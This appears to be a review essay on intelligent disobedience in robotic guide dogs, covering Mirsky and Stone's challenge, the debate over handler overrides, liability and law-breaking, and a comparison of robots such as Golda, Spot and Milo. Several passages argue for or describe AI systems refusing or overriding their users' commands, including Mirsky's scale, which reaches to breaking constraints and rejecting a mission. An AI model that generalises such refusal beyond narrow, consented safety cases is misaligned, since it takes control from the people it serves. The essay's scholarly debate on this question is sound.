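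Six months after the challenge paper, Mirsky and Stone (2021) compared the two frameworks in *Intelligent Disobedience and AI Rebel Agents in Assistive Robotics*. They concluded that intelligent disobedience is a special case of rebellion, in which the robot acts on its own initiative for the handler's benefit and its designers meant it to be able to refuse. Coman and Aha divide rebellion into four stages: pre-rebellion, deliberation, execution and post-rebellion. The challenge paper's steps give much more detail about the first two, such as which objectives the robot has to consider and why it needs to recognise the handler's plan, but cover little of the last two. Mirsky and Stone accept that a guide robot needs those stages as well, because it has to change the route in a way that the handler can understand and accept.

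The comparison also narrowed intelligent disobedience to rebellion meant to help the user. Mirsky and Stone exclude cases where a rebel agent acts for reasons that work against the user or have nothing to do with the user, such as using the robot's sensors to gather research data. The challenge paper had listed data collection for the robot's own improvement among its possible global objectives. Under the November definition, a robot that refused a turn just to collect data would not be showing intelligent disobedience.

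Arnold, Briggs and Scheutz (2022) objected in *Only Those Who Can Obey Can Disobey* that talk of disobedient robots tends to confuse disobedience with simply not conforming. They argued that true disobedience requires some understanding of the command. Mirsky agrees in a 2025 essay, giving the example of a factory arm that only seems to disobey when a faulty motor stops it. A guide dog arguably meets this standard, since it knows what "forward" means even if it doesn't know what a car can do. The distinction matters to handlers because a robot that has stopped for a van may feel the same through the harness as one with a jammed leg, and the handler needs to know which it is.

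A related objection is that a machine can't disobey, because its developers programmed it to refuse. Mirsky replies that the robot disobeys its user, whoever wrote the code. This is a good defence of the word "disobey", but it also means that a handler who argues with the robot at the kerb is disputing a decision its designers made earlier, and they aren't there to discuss it.

These researchers largely form one community. Mirsky, Aha and Briggs help to organise a workshop series on rebellion and disobedience in AI. In *The 5th Workshop on Rebellious and Disobedient Agents in AI*, the call for papers for the 2026 meeting, Mirsky (2025) argued that agents should not always obey. People who attend would be expected to agree, and most do. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that handlers or regulators would agree, and their disagreements about authority are more informative.

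### Four views of authority

Mirsky and Stone originally held that the robot should have the last word in specific, hazardous situations. Mirsky later placed this idea on a scale of autonomy, adapted from the one for self-driving cars, with a form of disobedience at each level.

| Level | How much the machine does by itself | Mirsky's example of disobedience |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing; it follows a fixed routine | A factory arm stops because of a faulty motor (only apparent disobedience) |
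| L1 | Supports what a person is doing | A grammar checker corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user dismissed the correction |
| L2 | Handles well-defined sub-tasks | A robot vacuum cleaner refuses to continue because a small animal is in its path |
| L3 | Everything, in some conditions | A surgical robot pauses a human operator's suturing when it detects bleeding |
| L4 | Everything, within constraints a person can enforce | A warehouse robot crosses a restricted zone in an emergency |
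| L5 | Everything, in all conditions | A farm-management system switches to a crop outside its original mission |

A guide dog that refuses to cross is at L2. It is at L3 when it pulls its handler around an obstacle, because it briefly controls where they both go. A robot that led its handler to another crossing would be at L3 for the same reason, so the challenge asks for both levels.

Mirsky sets three conditions for research on such machines. The machine and its human teammates should fully share the same aims, designers should clearly define the limits within which it may act alone, and human designers should keep ultimate control. The upper levels of the scale fit these conditions poorly, since disobedience means breaking a constraint at L4 and rejecting the mission at L5. The conditions are workable for a guide robot at L2 or L3. But ultimate control here belongs to designers working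 under regulation, not to the person holding the harness. The manufacturer would choose something like the value of *H* well before the walk.

Slavkovik and colleagues, by contrast, write that it is irresponsible, at least in some situations, not to let people have "the last word" over a machine's refusal. Under their proposal, the machine must give reasons that the user can examine. The user can then override the refusal by showing that they have the authority and accepting liability for what follows, after which the machine reconsiders the command. When the objection is ethical or legal, they want a more demanding process, in which the user argues the point in a structured dialogue.

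Mirsky and Stone are inconsistent about the most important case here, a refusal meant to protect the robot's owner. In one example, a robot guide dog's owner says "go" on a green light while a driver runs the red. They class this with cases where obeying would cause direct serious harm, and say that the human "should not have a choice to command the machine". But when they discuss safety in general, they argue that people should be able to override a refusal made for their own protection, and they repeat this in their summary table. They don't explain how to reconcile the two positions.

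One way to reconcile them is to ask what the person knows. When Slavkovik and colleagues argue for overrides, they have in mind a surgeon who understands that an operation is risky and judges it necessary. The handler at the green light hasn't noticed the car, so she hasn't accepted any risk. A robot could therefore allow an override only from a handler who has heard what the hazard is and had time to take it in. If there is no time for that, the robot should keep refusing. If the hazard is a narrow stretch of subway platform that the handler has walked past for years, she should be able to override the robot. The same rule might have saved the guide dog handler who tried to board a train that wasn't there, since a robot could have told her that the track was empty.

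This rule works less well when other people are in danger. Slavkovik and colleagues allow no override when a refusal protects people nearby, because those people can't consent to the risk. That seems right for a factory, but on a road it may take away most of the handler's power to override, since a pedestrian who steps out can also endanger a cyclist or a driver who swerves. A designer would have to specify how much risk to others cancels the handler's override.

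The two sides also differ on breaking the law. In *The Conversation* article *Why Robots Need to Be Able to Say "No"*, Scheutz writes that, in general, robots should never do anything illegal. Slavkovik and colleagues would let a user insist, provided the user understands that the act breaks a norm and takes responsibility for it. Suppose a handler wants to cross an empty street against the light, somewhere this is illegal. Sighted pedestrians often do this, but under Scheutz's rule a blind person with a robot could not, and so would have less freedom than they do. Slavkovik and colleagues' position is better here, at least if the robot can reliably tell that the street is empty.

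Mirsky and Stone held that designers become responsible once a robot can override its handler, and that a procedure for overruling the robot would return some of that responsibility to the handler. This transfer is hard to put into practice, because nobody can sensibly accept legal liability while standing at a kerb between two cars. The handler could agree to the terms beforehand, but that consent would cover dangers nobody had yet described to them, which makes it harder to call informed.

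A long explanation for a refusal takes the user's attention away from the traffic. Mirsky cites Vered and colleagues, who found that operators trusted a system more and performed better when they could ask for information as they needed it than when explanations came in a fixed sequence. This suggests that a guide robot should say only a word or two at the kerb, such as "car, left", and explain further if asked.

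The robot may also have to justify its decision afterwards. In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) sort deliberate rule violations into four types: direct violations, justified exceptions, civil disobedience and trolling. They count a robot guide dog backing away from a car that runs a red light as a justified exception, which should go unpunished. To go unpunished, an agent has to show that obeying was not workable. A guide robot could do this only if it kept a record of what it had sensed and why it refused. If the robot obeyed and an accident followed, the same record would help investigators find out whether it had detected the danger and let the handler go ahead anyway.

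## Guide robots built since 2021, measured against the five steps

Mirsky began work on her own guide robot at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. The university's *Robotic Guide Dog* (2022) quotes her calling it the lab's "flagship project", and the lab was holding a student competition to name the four-legged machine. Mirsky said most of the abilities she wanted to give it were cognitive. It would learn its handler's usual routes, and if a pavement was closed, it would tell the handler and find another way.

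The lab named its robot Golda, after the lab's acronym, GOLD. In Bar-Ilan University's *Even Better Than the Real Thing* (2023), an article in the president's annual report, Mirsky says that adding GPS would let Golda plan a route to a destination, which a dog can't do. She and her students were training it to follow social rules, such as not bumping into people or treading on someone's flowers for a short cut.

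Both articles are publicity, and neither reports a test. Mirsky, by then at Tufts University, reviewed her progress on the challenge in 2025 and chose the three studies described earlier, without mentioning Golda. As a result, Golda is known mainly from a list of aims, though it is the robot most closely tied to the challenge.

Other groups have published much more about their robots, but few were responding to the challenge. In 2026, Bar-Ilan's catalogue entry for Mirsky and Stone's paper showed nine citations, as counted by Scopus, a database of academic literature. That count probably misses some preprints, but it is small for a paper that called on a whole field to act. Two of the robot papers below cite it, one of them by mistake.

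### Binghamton's two robots

*Seeing-Eye Quadruped Navigation with Force Responsive Locomotion Control* (DeFazio, Hirota and Zhang, 2023) describes a robot that the handler steers by tugging on it. The team, at Binghamton University, wanted to copy the way handlers direct guide dogs, so the robot isn't given the destination. An expert marks decision points, such as corridor junctions, on a map. At each one, the handler tugs left or right and the robot takes that corridor, using a laser sensor to avoid obstacles.

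A robot that people steer by pulling has to stay upright when they pull. DeFazio and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to train their robot to walk in a simulator while being shoved repeatedly. In 1,000 simulated trials with one random shove each, the robot fell in 18% with this training and in 60% with a standard controller. A version that couldn't estimate the force of the shove fell in 19%, so nearly all the improvement came from the training.

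The estimate mattered more for understanding tugs. Using it, the real robot correctly identified a left tug followed by a right tug in all ten trials by someone who knew the system, and in 70% of 30 trials by three newcomers. All four people were robotics researchers. In the final demonstration, the robot guided a blindfolded person through a hallway while a sighted colleague called out the decision points.

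The balance result is probably the most useful for the challenge, because a robot can't hold a handler back at a kerb if the handler can pull it over. But this robot follows any tug it detects. DeFazio and colleagues list intelligent disobedience as future work and cite Mirsky and Stone for the idea. The citation is the clearest link between the challenge and a robot built outside Mirsky's group.

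The same laboratory's next robot can hold a conversation. Hayamizu, DeFazio and colleagues (2026), in *From Woofs to Words*, combined a large language model with planning software that has information about the building. If the handler says "I'm thirsty", the robot might offer the kitchen, which is three minutes away through one door, or a water fountain, which is one minute away with no doors on the way. Once the handler chooses, the robot describes the surroundings as they walk. The paper doesn't cite the challenge and explicitly excludes situations in which the robot disobeys.

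Seven legally blind people aged 40 to 68 tried the robot in an office building, though the researchers excluded one who did not meet the vision requirement. An operator drove the robot throughout for safety, so the study tested its conversation, not its guiding. Participants walked to a conference room three times: once with no talk on the way, once with descriptions of the surroundings, and once with both descriptions and route information. They rated the usefulness of the spoken interface at 4.33 out of 5 in the first condition and 4.83 in the last. Their rating of the robot's safety fell from 4.00 to 3.83, a difference of one point in the six participants' combined scores.

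The questionnaire asked participants whether they would prefer a guide dog to the robot for the same task. Agreement rose from 3.17 when the robot didn't talk to 3.67 with the full system, so the talking robot apparently made people slightly keener on a dog. Hayamizu and colleagues instead present the higher score as a point in the robot's favour. With six participants, the difference could easily be due to chance or a misread question.

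They also tested whether the system could identify a user's destination. Sixteen students imagined being blind and supplied 77 requests, such as wanting something to drink. GPT-4 then played a user who wouldn't name the destination unless asked, and the system found the right one in 94.8% of these conversations. This is good evidence that a robot can learn a destination by asking, at least when it has a list of possible places and the user answers cooperatively. The system doesn't infer anything from how the handler walks.

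### Robots that avoid collisions by fixed rules

*Transforming a Quadruped into a Guide Robot for the Visually Impaired* (Kim, Kothari and colleagues, Georgia Tech, 2023) names intelligent disobedience as one reason guiding a person is harder than ordinary robot navigation, but doesn't cite the challenge. The robot takes four spoken commands (forward, left, right and stop) and uses action shielding to protect the handler.

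The shield has to predict where the handler will be, because people holding a harness lag behind when the robot turns, then drift back into position. The researchers measured this lag in three blind or visually impaired people and six sighted ones. Before each step, the shield calculates the area that robot and handler would sweep through together, and rules the step out if the laser sensor detects something there. In simulations with ideal sensors, the shield raised the share of runs without a collision from 32% to 92%. With noisy sensors, the share rose from 52% to 72%, or to 84% if the robot had also trained with a weaker version of the shield.

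The shield is a hard safety constraint by the 2021 definition, since it blocks a step into a wall wherever the handler is going. The robot's response to badly timed commands is closer to what Mirsky and Stone wanted. If the handler says "left" too early, the robot carries on to the next available turn, or stops if there isn't one. Obeying literally would take the handler into a wall, so this is a small case of the imperfect instruction Mirsky and Stone describe. However, Kim and colleagues got this behaviour by rewarding the robot for travelling far in roughly the commanded direction, and the robot has no model of what the handler believes. The finished robot led a blindfolded sighted person along three indoor routes of 121 to 146 metres without a collision.

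*System Configuration and Navigation of a Guide Dog Robot* (2022) describes Summer, a robot from the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The handler's command is one of several factors in Summer's choice of path, so the robot could reject an obstructed path even if the handler asked for it. The researchers tested Summer with a blindfolded handler.

A team at the Mila institute in Montreal released Milo in July 2026. It needs neither a map nor an outside computer. *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (Golemo, Moniz and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial four-legged robot fitted with a small computer and a handle that senses where the handler is. Buttons on the handle start and stop the robot, change its speed, and tell it to turn at the next opportunity. The design is open source. Mila's *Milo, The First Fully Autonomous Robot Guide Dog* gives a price of under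 $2,000. If Milo could do a guide dog's job, that price would easily meet Mirsky and Stone's aim of costing much less than a dog.

Milo can't yet cross streets. As a hard safety constraint, a separate filter slows, stops or sidesteps the robot near obstacles. Milo's tests were very small. On a curving footbridge, a simpler controller that ignored the handler's position led the handler into the edge of the course in all three runs. Milo's controller avoided this in its three runs, but the robot had two collisions at higher speeds and the researchers had to step in. Around a rubbish bin and a planter, Milo again kept the handler clear but touched the planter in two of three runs. Golemo and colleagues abandoned a measured test with pedestrians because they couldn't repeat it consistently. They report no blind participants and don't cite the challenge.

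Fixed rules can also get in the way of guiding. In *See Spot Guide*, Hata, Trikasemsak and colleagues (2024) tested Spot, Boston Dynamics' large four-legged industrial robot, with 20 sighted people and a blind co-designer with decades of guide dog experience. Everyone completed the indoor tasks. However, Spot's built-in obstacle avoidance makes it stop at crowds, which handlers sometimes command a dog to push through. Spot also moved away from its handler if the handler blocked one of its cameras. *See Spot Guide* lists intelligent disobedience as "possible" for Spot, but then states that neither Spot nor any other robot used in this type of research could yet do it.

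The Spot paper is the one that miscites Mirsky and Stone. It credits them with an experiment in which people walked past a robot, but their 2021 paper contains no experiments. Hata and colleagues may have had in mind a study such as *Look to my Lead*, which Mirsky and Stone co-wrote with Chonkar, Hemkumar and others, on how a leash changes people's perceptions of a four-legged robot.

### What handlers want

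UMass Amherst's *To Optimize Guide-Dog Robots, First Listen to the Visually Impaired* describes how the interviews by Hwang and colleagues changed the team's plans. Donghyun Kim, who runs the laboratory, says the team had first imagined a robot like a self-driving car, which would take the user to a given destination. Handlers told them that the handler usually chooses the route, though a dog may learn a regular one and follow it without directions. Kim concluded that the robot should be neither fully passive nor fully autonomous, because either would make the handler feel unsafe.

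About 90% of those interviewed also mentioned battery life. A robot would need to run for about two hours to cover a commute, and Spot runs for about 90 minutes. Kim says that after 40 years of research, none of these robots was in actual use. *Understanding Expectations for a Robotic Guide Dog for Visually Impaired People* (2025), a study with 18 participants, found that they differed in how they wanted the robot to walk, navigate and communicate, and recommends letting users customise it.

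Preferences can also change with practice. In *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?*, Hata, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2026) had six blind people walk through a Tokyo museum with a wheeled, suitcase-shaped robot once a week for three weeks. The robot received its destination from a phone and drove itself there. When people or objects blocked the way, participants could speak up, move the obstacle, or press a button to make the robot say "Excuse me, please move" or ask for help.

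Most users came to let the robot speak for them. By the third week, four of the six did so on more than 90% of the occasions when they acted, including one man who had started at 20%. Several said its voice carried better in a noisy room. Another man went from 0% to 57% and then down to 12.5%, but those last two figures come from only seven or eight occasions each.

In *CMU Study Shows How Blind People Share Control With Robots*, Lindahl (2026) quotes Chieko Asakawa, one of the researchers, as saying that good systems should prioritise flexibility and user control. The rise in delegation is compatible with that, because participants chose to delegate each time and could stop whenever they liked. It is little evidence that they would accept intelligent disobedience, since someone who is happy for a robot to say "excuse me" may still object when it holds them back at a kerb. Hata and colleagues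 write that a robot should enhance the user's autonomy and not override it, which is hard to reconcile with giving the robot the final decision.

When the museum robot stopped, it gave a short spoken reason, such as "There are suitcases ahead." Participants also learned to read its movements. One woman waited because she took its small shifts back and forth to mean that it was looking for a way through. A handler at a kerb might make the same guess about a robot that had stopped for a van, and step around the robot.

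### Does a guide robot need to know the destination?

How handlers work with dogs raises an objection to the challenge itself. Kim and colleagues write that, except on routine trips, "the guide dog is not typically aware of the goal or path", yet dogs still refuse unsafe commands. In the Israel Guide Dog Center's *What Is Intelligent Disobedience?* (2025), a handler, Eitan, recalls hearing the beep of a pedestrian light and telling his dog, Luna, to go forward. She didn't move, and when he repeated the command she backed up slightly. Moments later, a motorcycle ran the red light.

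Luna may well have known where she and Eitan were going, since they had walked that route hundreds of times, but she didn't need to know in order to refuse. The motorcycle would have been just as dangerous whatever their destination. If a fixed rule about moving vehicles is enough for this refusal, Mirsky and Stone's five steps require more than a guide dog actually does.

The objection seems right about the refusal itself, but the best reply concerns what the robot does next. Choosing another crossing, objecting early to a turn towards an unsafe one, and making Golda's intended detour around a closed pavement all depend on the destination. A dog can't do these things reliably on an unfamiliar route, so they belong mostly to the part of the challenge about surpassing a dog.

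But this reply only shows that the robot needs the goal, which it can often get without having to recognise it. The museum robot got its destination from a phone, and Binghamton's talking robot asks the handler. Recognition is still useful if the handler changes their mind halfway, prefers not to say where they are going, or is listening to traffic when the robot asks. None of these studies measured how often these situations occur.

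The robots built so far don't have to infer the user's destination. Some, such as Milo, take directions turn by turn and never learn the destination, so they can't propose a sensible detour. Others are given the destination at the start.

### The robots compared

None of these teams reports testing whether its robot would refuse an unsafe command from a blind handler. Most haven't yet let the robot lead blind people by itself. The Spot team relied mainly on sighted participants, partly because it wasn't confident that the robot could lead someone safely on stairs. The museum robot drove itself with blind users, but indoors, and the study included no unsafe commands.

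In the table, "tested" includes simulations and demonstrations with sighted people. Under global objectives, "tested" means only that the robot avoided obstacles. "Fixed rule" means a hard safety constraint.

| Robot | Global objectives | Local objectives | Plan recognition | Consistency check | Mediation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golda (Bar-Ilan) | Proposed | Proposed: planning a route to a destination | Proposed in part: learning usual routes | Proposed: detecting unsafe commands | Proposed: detour around a closed pavement |
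| Summer (UMass Amherst, 2022) | Tested | Absent | Absent | Fixed rule | Tested: chooses a clearer path |
| Tug-steered robot (Binghamton, 2023) | Tested | Absent | Absent: follows each tug | Fixed rule; refusal proposed | Proposed |
| Shielded robot (Georgia Tech, 2023) | Tested | Absent | Tested in part: corrects mistimed turns | Fixed rule | Tested: sidesteps obstacles |
| Spot (2024) | Tested | Absent: follows a planned route | Absent | Fixed rule; refusal "possible" | Absent |
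| Talking robot (Binghamton, 2026) | Not tested with blind users: an operator drove | Tested: asks for the destination | Absent: handler chooses from options | Absent | Absent |
| Museum robot (Tokyo, 2026) | Tested with blind users | Absent: a phone sets the destination | Absent | Fixed rule | Tested in part: stops and explains why |
| Milo (Mila, 2026) | Tested | Absent | Absent: follows turn buttons | Fixed rule | Tested: slows, stops or sidesteps |
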